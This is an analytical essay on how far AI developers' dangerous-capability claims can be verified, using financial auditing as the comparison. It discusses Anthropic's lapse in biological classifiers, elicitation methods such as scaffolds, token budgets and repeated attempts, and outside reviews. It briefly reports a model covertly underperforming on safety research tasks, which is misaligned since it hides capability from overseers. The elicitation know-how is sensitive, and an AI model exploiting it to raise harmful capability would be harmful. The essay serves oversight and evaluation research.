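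Chaudhury's result is more relevant to frontier developers, whose disclosures prompted the study, but it is a proof of concept with a small sample. Even if the 61 claims were drawn at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. Mahule's sample is larger but less relevant to frontier developers, because most publishers on Hugging Face are much smaller and Stanford's researchers, not the developers, write the HELM reports. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but over 80% had nothing on how the model arrives at its outputs (interpretability).

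A claim can fail Chaudhury's test and still be true, so these percentages do not show how many of the claims are false. A company's cash balance would fail too, because nobody can verify it from the annual report alone. Investors accept the balance because an auditor with access to the books and the bank has checked it. When an AI claim fails the test, usually no auditor with comparable access has checked it.

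### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Records can show the state of the safeguards. Anthropic's case for known biological weapons, where it treats its recent models as having passed the threshold, depends heavily on those safeguards. The main ones are classifiers, separate AI programs that screen exchanges with a model and block those that might help someone build a weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but it disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that they had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. On these platforms, people working for outside vendors talk to the models and rate their answers.

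According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating fixed answers. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, and it thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

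The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone who searched the log for dangerous requests from the vendors would have found none, even if the vendors had made some.

Anthropic would probably have found the fault within a day if it had compared the number of exchanges its models answered with the number its classifiers screened. The feedback platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day on average, and the classifiers screened none of them. This check doesn't require deciding what makes a biology question dangerous. Banks and payment companies routinely compare totals between systems in the same way, without needing to know whether any individual payment is suspicious.

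Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the human users had written during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers in order to test a model. Staff read the other 62 in full, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have harmful as well as legitimate uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

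This is decent evidence that the vendors' staff did not misuse the models on a large scale, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic noted that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed, yet its staff did not read most of the red-teaming transcripts. They read 30, at most 8% of those flagged, so they would probably have missed a single malicious conversation among the 378. thezvi also doubts that short conversations are harmless, because someone stuck on one step of a project may need only one good answer.

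Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report contains another example, which thezvi recounts. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts of AI deception out of the training data were misconfigured and removed nothing, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

Anthropic also corrected its previous Risk Report. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, it had rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons "very low". It now judges that the risk was "low" at the time, and admits that it had not considered the feedback platforms in the February report.

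The nearest equivalent in finance is a restatement. Under US accounting rules, a company that changes an estimate because of new information adjusts only its current and future accounts. If it overlooked facts that existed when it prepared the accounts, that is an error, and it must correct the earlier accounts if the error is material. By this test, Anthropic's February rating was an error, because the classifiers were already off and Anthropic could have found out.

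A restatement gives investors the old and new figures side by side, showing, for example, that a reported profit of $40 million was really $25 million. The difference between "very low" and "low" risk is much harder to measure, and thezvi doubts that the ratings have strict definitions. A US-listed company that decides investors can no longer rely on its past accounts must also say so publicly within four business days, and an auditor examines the corrected annual figures. Anthropic closed the gap in April and disclosed it on 14 August. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, has been able to request an outside review of Risk Reports, but it had not done so for this Risk Report.

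The outside review that took place covered a different section, on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic gave fuller access to an instance of its own model Mythos 5, which compared the section's draft with internal Slack messages, documents and code to look for anything the company had misrepresented or left out. According to The Next Web, the model took 24 minutes and judged one passage to be "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair and published the section without fully addressing it.

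No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, as The Next Web points out. Other developers may have had no such failures, or they may not have compared their records closely enough to find them.

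## What it shows when a test finds no dangerous capability

Even with accurate test logs, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacks a dangerous capability or because the testers failed to elicit it. The developer usually decides how much work goes into elicitation, so a reader has to examine that work before relying on a low score.

### Why a score is only a lower bound

Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 50% on a set of cyberattack tasks and has in mind an attacker with $10,000 to spend. Call the threshold T and the attacker's budget B. The threshold claim is then:

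*highest score from any method that costs B or less < T*

Evaluators can't try every method. Suppose they try three. A plain prompt gets 12%, a longer prompt with worked examples gets 21%, and a set of hacking tools gets 34%. They know that the highest score achievable within the budget is at least 34%, but it could be 35% or 90%. The 34% result leaves the claim open, though a result of 55% would have refuted it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) states the general rule that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

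A score can also be too high, for instance if the test questions were in the model's training data. But weak effort only makes scores too low, which makes the model look safer and benefits the developer. A developer that stops after the first method publishes 12%, saves money and may avoid paying for extra safeguards. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers who expect a low score have little reason to continue once they see one, while they have strong reason to keep working on benchmarks that attract customers. A reader can therefore learn something by comparing the effort behind the dangerous-capability tests with the effort behind those benchmarks in the same system card.

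That comparison works only if the card reports the effort correctly. Six days after publishing its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of a test in the section on general capabilities. The card had given a limit of 1 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), but the budget was unlimited, and readers could not have detected the error from the score.

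Auditors face a similar asymmetry with debts. A company that reports owing $40 million may owe more, and every unpaid bill the auditor misses makes the accounts look better. So the auditor checks January and February payments for bills that belonged in December, asks the company's lawyers about pending claims, and may write to suppliers. Suppliers keep their own records and want their money, so most missing bills surface within months. By contrast, nobody outside the laboratory has a list of the methods an evaluator didn't try.

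According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't specify how they were elicited is a claim about one testing configuration. This matters more the more the score changes with the configuration.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

In an early attempt to measure this, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving finished models in 2023. They estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gain as each technique. For most techniques, the answer was more than five times as much, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers have long since replaced the models in the survey, but researchers have measured most of the same techniques on recent ones.

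The easiest technique is to change the prompt. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes many choices of this kind that affect a score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the wording of the prompt and a few settings. A difference of six percentage points can matter when a score is as close to the threshold as Mythos 5.1's was on one of Anthropic's biology tasks.

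Scaffolds usually make a larger difference. A scaffold is the software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to it. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a controlled comparison of three scaffolds with five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The study used 139 of these tasks, with three attempts at each. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting. The other two make it plan first, and one of those adds a third role that reviews the work. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed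 Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but among Anthropic's three models, the strongest gained the most from a more elaborate scaffold on the harder questions. The simple scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, which may account for part of the gap. A software fault spoiled many of the runs with the two more elaborate scaffolds, and the 28-point figure excludes those runs. If they are counted as wrong answers, as they would be by an evaluator who did not notice the fault, the gap for Opus falls by half, to 14 points.

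Other studies found much smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their models. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When METR resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold, a simple loop, in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. OpenAI's Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. METR suggests that such products work less well when no user checks in on them, as in its tests. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens as another for each task it solved. An attacker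 with a fixed budget could therefore solve up to 40 times as many tasks with the more efficient scaffold.

An evaluator cannot tell beforehand whether the next scaffold will add nothing to a model's score or 28 points. If the model scores about 15% with each of three quite different scaffolds, the developer has better grounds for claiming that it lacks the dangerous capability than if it had been tested with only one.

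### More tokens per attempt

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, partly to save money. The model uses tokens to reason, call tools and check its work. If it reaches the limit before finishing, the evaluator records a failure, even though the model might have succeeded with more tokens.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how the token limit affects models' success on hacking tasks. In its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a model scored 40% with 10 million tokens and 44% with 20 million, one would expect 48% with 40 million and 52%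 with 80 million. A developer that set its threshold for dangerous capability at 50% could report any of the first three results as a pass.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, defined here as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on hacking tasks, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A threshold set at one working day would fall between these two estimates. In another AISI test, models attack a simulated company network in a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the sequence with a budget below 30 million tokens.

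Many attackers can afford large token budgets. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay much more in total because they have to run many tasks and attempt each one several times.

The benefit varies a great deal by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. It raised the token limits well above the usual ones and let the models submit an answer more than once. The table gives the average gains in points.

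| Benchmark | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
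| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, so adding them would count some of the gain twice. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. On the two software benchmarks, the gain from a higher token limit is small partly because the usual limit is already high. AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. METR also found that raising Claude Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the model's time horizon.

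### A 2% chance, repeated

A model that solves a task in only 2% of attempts can be more dangerous than it looks, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of at least one success. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, this would cost about $1,000.

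An evaluator who makes only ten attempts at the same task has an 82% chance of seeing no success, and might well report that the model cannot do it. Falling prices also help the attacker. Someone with $500 can afford 50 attempts at $10 each, for a 64% chance of at least one success. If the price halves, they can afford 100 attempts and the chance rises to 87%, although the model has not changed.

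The calculation applies to a single task. An average of 2% over 50 tasks could mean that the model has a 2% chance of solving each one, in which case a hundred attempts at each would solve most of them. It could also mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 49, in which case more attempts would not help. A reader needs the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

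The attacker must also recognize a success. McFadyen and colleagues ran each test twice, once telling the model whether each submission was correct and once telling it nothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even without feedback, the model got credit if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a user who received ten answers would still have to pick the right one. Scores on most of the benchmarks fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer.

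This matters even more for a project with several steps. Suppose there are five steps and the model has a 2% chance of getting each one right. If the attacker can check every step before going on, 100 attempts at each give a 49% chance of completing all five. If the attacker finds out only at the end, each attempt at the whole project has about a 3 in 1 billion chance of success. Hackers usually learn within seconds whether they have broken into a system. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may wait weeks for a laboratory result and be unable to interpret it. So a developer has a better case for disregarding rare successes in biology than in cybersecurity.

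### Further training and versions without refusals

Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the kind of task in the test. This is relevant when outsiders could do the same because the developer has published the model's weights or someone has stolen them. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that fine-tuned open models closed between 24.7% and 38.8% of the gap to a stronger model on a set of chemical weapons tasks.

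A model can also score low because it refuses to answer, so developers run some tests on a "helpful only" version without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared open models with and without their safeguards and found that the difference in effective dangerous capability grew with model size. It covered only two families of models and estimated dangerous knowledge from harmless questions.

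In the cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the model performed about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, when safeguards were on. It was somewhat more capable on most of the tests when they were off. Anyone who had tested only the safeguarded version would have missed this increase. The card's results come from the safeguarded version unless otherwise noted, so readers have to check which version each test used.

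Models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, or underperform without saying so, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra in its November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. In that model's system card, quoted by Transformer, OpenAI had written that it "would likely be unable to catch" covert underperformance.

### Three hundred failures and three hundred invoices

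If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at higher rates the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. By the rule of three, the upper bound after *n* trials without a success is about 3 divided by *n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is roughly −3.

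At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that an attacker making 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance, the evaluator would need about 5,800 straight failures. At $10 an attempt, that would cost about $58,000 for a single task. A frontier developer can afford this for a few important tasks, but hardly for hundreds.

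Auditors use the same arithmetic. Suppose a company issued 30,000 invoices last year, totaling $60 million, and the auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds no errors. The upper bound on the error rate is again about 1%, or 300 invoices. If all 300 were fictitious and of average size, the company would have overstated its revenue by about $600,000. An auditor who considers errors material only above $3 million can stop checking invoices at that point.

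Dishonest managers could exploit random sampling, because a single fake invoice for $5 million has only a 1% chance of being among the 300. Auditors therefore sample dollars instead of invoices. If they pick one dollar in every $200,000 and check the invoice it belongs to, they are certain to check every invoice of $200,000 or more. When the sample contains no errors, they multiply the interval by 3.0, the factor given in the standard tables for this method. This is the rule of three again, and it gives the same bound of $600,000.

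An auditor can generalize from 300 invoices to 30,000 because the population is finite, the company has a numbered list of it, and the auditor picks the sample at random. By contrast, people might try an unlimited number of prompts, tools and scaffolds to misuse a model, and nobody has a list of them. The evaluator chooses which methods to test by judgment, while attackers look for ones that work and can share them.

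The 300 failed attempts sample only what this model does with this prompt, scaffold and token limit. The 1% bound is sound for that combination, but it doesn't apply to a different scaffold, even one that a competent attacker would try in the first week. Making 5,800 attempts instead of 300 would tighten the bound for the tested combination but still provide no bound for another scaffold.

The population also changes after the test. Last year's invoices don't change, but a model that failed at a task in March may have better tools in June, and its users may be able to afford ten times as many tokens. The evaluator would have to repeat the test to see whether the result still holds.

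### When a low score is persuasive

Tests can sometimes support a threshold claim, even though they cannot prove that a capability is absent. Auditors reach opinions without proving that a company has no hidden debts, once they have searched hard enough where such debts usually turn up. Several kinds of evidence can similarly make a low score more convincing.

A negative result is more informative if the score has stopped rising as the model gets more tokens. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on HealthBench stopped improving within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens, so a shortage of tokens probably did not hold them back. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance was still rising at the highest token budgets, so the scores are only a minimum estimate of what the models can do. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative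 budget" for each kind of test, the point beyond which extra tokens no longer help a model complete harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a plateau depends on the testing method as well as the model. The score might start rising again with a different scaffold.

Evaluators can also read the transcripts of failed attempts. When METR examined tasks where the commercial scaffolds had done surprisingly badly, it found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR corrected the scores. A model that fails in this way, or stops one step short, gets the same zero as one that cannot start the task, but it is much closer to the threshold.

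A developer can also leave a margin below the threshold. In the example with the 50% threshold, a best score of 34% leaves 16 points. An untried scaffold as helpful as the best one Starace found for Opus 4.7 would use up that margin, but not the 35 points left by a best score of 15%. This is only a rough guide, since a gain on general-assistant tasks may not carry over to hacking. METR used a margin of time when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It aggressively extrapolated the trend in time horizons over the next six months and still found the risk low, though it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. For part of this assessment, METR relied on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation.

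Developers sometimes argue by comparison instead. Anthropic decided in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 had not reached its automated research threshold because its capabilities fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already assessed. This reasoning has some merit because, if testers put too little effort into both models, both scores will be too low but the stronger model may still score higher.

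McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores when the token budget is large. Two models of different generations can score about the same with a small budget but very differently with a large one. On AISI's hacking tasks, estimated progress over the past year was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A developer that relies on a comparison with an older model therefore needs to test both models with a large budget, or preferably with several budgets.

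### What a report has to disclose

The most detailed published requirements on elicitation are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The code defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", which is close to the highest score within a budget. Developers that sign the code must use techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimize both under-elicitation and the risk of deception by the model. At a minimum, they must match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools that ordinary users are likely to have.

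Under the code, evaluators must also have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower the scores. The code describes 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, including design and analysis, but it does not specify a number of tokens, attempts or scaffolds. Two developers could therefore both claim to meet the state of the art even if one allows 2.5 million tokens per task and the other 50 million. That difference moved AISI's estimate from 2 hours to 14.

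Developers must describe their elicitation in a report to the Commission's AI Office and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to rule out even common faults. If all five look fine, the exact calculation behind the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of runs spoiled by a fault. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The public may see only a summary, and so depends on what developers choose to put in their system cards.

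The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had disclosed as of November 2025 with the code's requirements. It found no mention of elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each described several techniques, such as multiple attempts at hacking tasks. OpenAI said it had used custom training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but did not specify in which tests.

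The table lists what a reader would need to judge the effort behind a low score, alongside what the code requires developers to do or to tell the AI Office.

| What the report should disclose | What the EU code requires |
|---|---|
| The version of the model tested, and whether it still refused dangerous requests | Access for evaluators, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards; a comparison of scores across versions |
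| Every scaffold, tool set and style of prompt tried, with the score for each | A description of the elicitation and a comparison of scores across test settings |
| Limits on tokens, time and cost per attempt, and whether the score was still rising at the limit | "Adequate" computing budgets; no figure, and no explicit duty to show how the score changes with the budget |
| The number of attempts at each task, how the score combines them, and whether the model learned which answers were correct | A description of the scoring; large enough samples are an example of good practice |
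| Whether the testers fine-tuned the model, and how much | Fine-tuning is one example of a suitable technique |
| Runs lost to software faults or refusals, with transcripts picked at random | Engineering support to find and fix such faults; at least five random samples per evaluation |
| Any checks for deliberate underperformance | Techniques that minimize the risk of deception during tests |
| The attacker's assumed skill and budget, and the margin between the best score and the threshold | Elicitation that at least matches the relevant attackers; details of safety margins |
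| Changes that would make the result out of date | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail; an update if new tools or more computing power materially change the model's capabilities |

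## What an outside reviewer can certify

An auditor can confirm a cash balance by sending the bank a letter, but nobody can confirm a bank's reserve for bad loans, because most of the losses it covers have not happened yet. Auditors must still give an opinion on accounts that contain many such estimates. The methods they use to audit estimates suit claims about whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold better than confirmation letters do.

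### Three ways to audit an estimate

The PCAOB's standard on accounting estimates, AS 2501, allows auditors to test the process management used, develop their own estimate, or look at what happened after the date of the accounts. They can also combine these approaches.

Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion and reports a reserve of $20 million for loan losses at 31 December. Management expects borrowers to default on 4% of the loans and the bank to lose half the money on those, which gives 0.04 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $20 million. An auditor can test this process by checking that the list of loans is complete, repeating the calculation, and asking why management chose 4% if, say, 6% of the loans defaulted in the last recession. The auditor can also build a separate model to make an independent estimate. If that model supports a range from $23 million to $30 million, the auditor treats the reserve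 as $3 million too low, the distance to the nearest end of the range. Auditors usually sign several weeks after the year ends, so they can also use evidence from later events. If a borrower who had already missed payments in the autumn goes bankrupt in February, the loan was probably bad in December too.

A reviewer can apply all three approaches to a threshold claim, but each requires different access. To test the developer's process, a reviewer needs test logs, transcripts, questionnaires and staff who will answer questions, but not necessarily the model. Testing the process shows whether the developer had good reasons for its claim, though the claim can be true even if those reasons were bad.

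To make an independent estimate, the reviewer has to test the model, including a version without safeguards, with a large token budget and enough time. The result is less useful than the auditor's range because, like the developer's own score, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A higher score would show that the developer's figure was too low, and a matching score would be some evidence for the developer's claim.

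To check a claim against later events, the reviewer needs incident reports, records of how people have used the model, and time. A balance sheet describes a date in the past, so an auditor can wait a few weeks for such events. A developer usually makes a threshold claim on the day it releases a model, when there are no later events to examine. By the time they occur, the public has already been exposed to whatever risk the model poses. This approach works better for periodic risk reports, which cover models already in use.

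### METR's review of a "very low" risk

METR used all three approaches when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's official review ran from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic gave METR a nonpublic document with the questions from a staff survey, some results of internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and an internal review of the report. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

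Most of Anthropic's automated tests had saturated, so its case rested mainly on a survey that 16 employees answered. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met this threshold.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than the lowest, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no. METR's original review called the miscount a significant issue. An accurate summary would have said that, after the follow-up, 15 participants put the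 chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and dropped the point from an updated version of its review, although it recommends that readers use the original.

The questionnaire's design matters more than the miscount. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance and one who thought there was a 0.1% chance would both have chosen the lowest answer, so even 16 clear answers in that category could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

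METR also noted that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If some people change their minds when asked to reconsider, asking only those five can only lower the count of worrying answers. An auditor would have the same concern about a company that rechecked only the invoices that reduced its profit. METR rated this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It told employees that their answers would help rule the next risk level in or out, and the table with the crucial question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

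METR also doubts that employees can judge these things accurately, because of its own experiments on programmers. In its 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

Some of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically before that point, for instance by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing AI research with fields such as biology.

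METR found that the evidence in the report did not establish that the risk was very low, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. It still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR had measured the model's time horizon itself, and Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

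In an auditor's terms, METR tested the process by examining the survey, made an independent estimate by measuring the time horizon, and used later events by considering the months of public use. The process did badly in that test, but the other two kinds of evidence supported the claim. Both are limited, because the time horizon was measured on software tasks and a lack of public reports is weak evidence about what happens inside a laboratory, where the effects of automated AI research would appear first. METR also found Anthropic's private information on the model's mistakes and its capability index useful, though not sufficient.

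By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. An audit opinion on last year's accounts does not cover this year's either, but a company's business rarely changes as much in three months as Anthropic's best model did.

### Sound conclusion, weak process

Auditors of larger US-listed companies give two opinions each year, one on the financial statements and one on the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in those statements. A company with bad controls can still receive a clean opinion on its statements if the auditor does enough extra testing to be satisfied with the figures. METR's verdict on the February report resembles this combination, though METR gave much weaker assurance than an audit would.

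Reviewers can give a third kind of opinion, on whether a frontier developer followed its own safety framework. They can usually use dated files and interviews to establish such things as whether the developer ran the promised tests before the deadline and whether the right person approved the release. Anthropic's discovery in 2024 that it had finished some evaluations three days late is a typical finding. A reviewer with full access to the records could probably give something close to reasonable assurance on compliance today.

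A developer can comply with its framework and still be wrong about whether its model crosses a threshold. If the framework requires only that the developer consult its researchers before deciding whether a model could replace them, a survey of 16 people meets the requirement, however poorly the questions are worded. A developer could also violate its framework by missing every deadline, even if its model is harmless. And since developers write their own frameworks, they can make compliance easier by promising less.

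Professional standards allow accountants to give an opinion on a company's statement only if they can judge it by criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An AI developer's claim that it "completed the evaluations within three months" would meet this standard. If the developer claimed that its model "does not significantly help a novice" without defining "significantly", a careful accountant would have to decline the work or insist on a narrower claim.

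### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an outside review need to know how much the reviewer could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. The costs in the table are the paper's loose estimates, and the conclusions paraphrase its examples.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What a reviewer might conclude | What could still go unnoticed |
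|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of key models' internals; log samples, decision records, staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Undisclosed models or training; sophisticated fraud |
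| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Every model in full; all relevant staff; continuous monitoring | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of facilities at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

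The AAL-1 conclusion takes the same form as an accountant's report on quarterly figures, in which the accountant states only that a limited review found nothing that needed correcting. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call such work an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's work on the February report was closest to AAL-1, because METR saw selected documents and had to rely on the company's account of much else.

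At AAL-1 and AAL-2, reviewers can find mistakes and careless work but are unlikely to detect deliberate deception. Financial auditors must plan their work to detect material fraud as well as error, so AAL-3 is the closest match to reasonable assurance.

Higher levels also help with honest mistakes about what to examine. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which a reviewer checks a company's main product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. In 2025, a reviewer who tested only Anthropic's public products would have found the biological classifiers working and missed that they were off on the company's feedback platforms. A review can also go out of date if the company changes a filter or adds a tool the following week. Continuous monitoring is meant to catch such changes.

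However, none of the example conclusions is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The AAL-3 and AAL-4 examples concern training runs and restrictions, which reviewers can establish from good records. More access makes it less likely that the developer is hiding something, but the reviewer may still miss what a better scaffold would reveal. At AAL-3, reviewers would also study the models' internals in depth. This might uncover a capability that ordinary tests had missed, but nobody has yet shown that it can reliably rule one out.

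Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 depends on a complete account of the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the figures, and on cryptographic proof that training happened as logged. Both remain technically hard. Methods that would let outsiders test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets are also immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, using secure enclaves on NVIDIA chips, but only for small models not in commercial use. For AAL-4, inspectors would have to check chips for tampering, sometimes by destroying samples.

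Some of the obstacles are organizational. AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors on multi-year contracts, funding from outside the company under review, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. In January 2026, the authors thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

### The failure rate of financial audits

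Real financial audits often fall short of the ideal, so comparing AI reviews with that ideal would be unfair. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they examined, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

A deficiency of this kind means that, in the inspectors' view, the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still have been right. The PCAOB also picks many of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. METR's finding about Anthropic was of the same type, because METR accepted the conclusion but not the evidence Anthropic had published for it.

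Restatements are a more direct measure of wrong accounts. US-listed companies made about 1,800 in 2006 but only a few hundred a year recently, except in 2021, when they made well over a thousand, mostly because shell companies had misclassified certain share warrants. These counts include only errors that somebody found and the company corrected, so a low count can mean good accounts or poor detection. Some restatements also correct unaudited quarterly figures.

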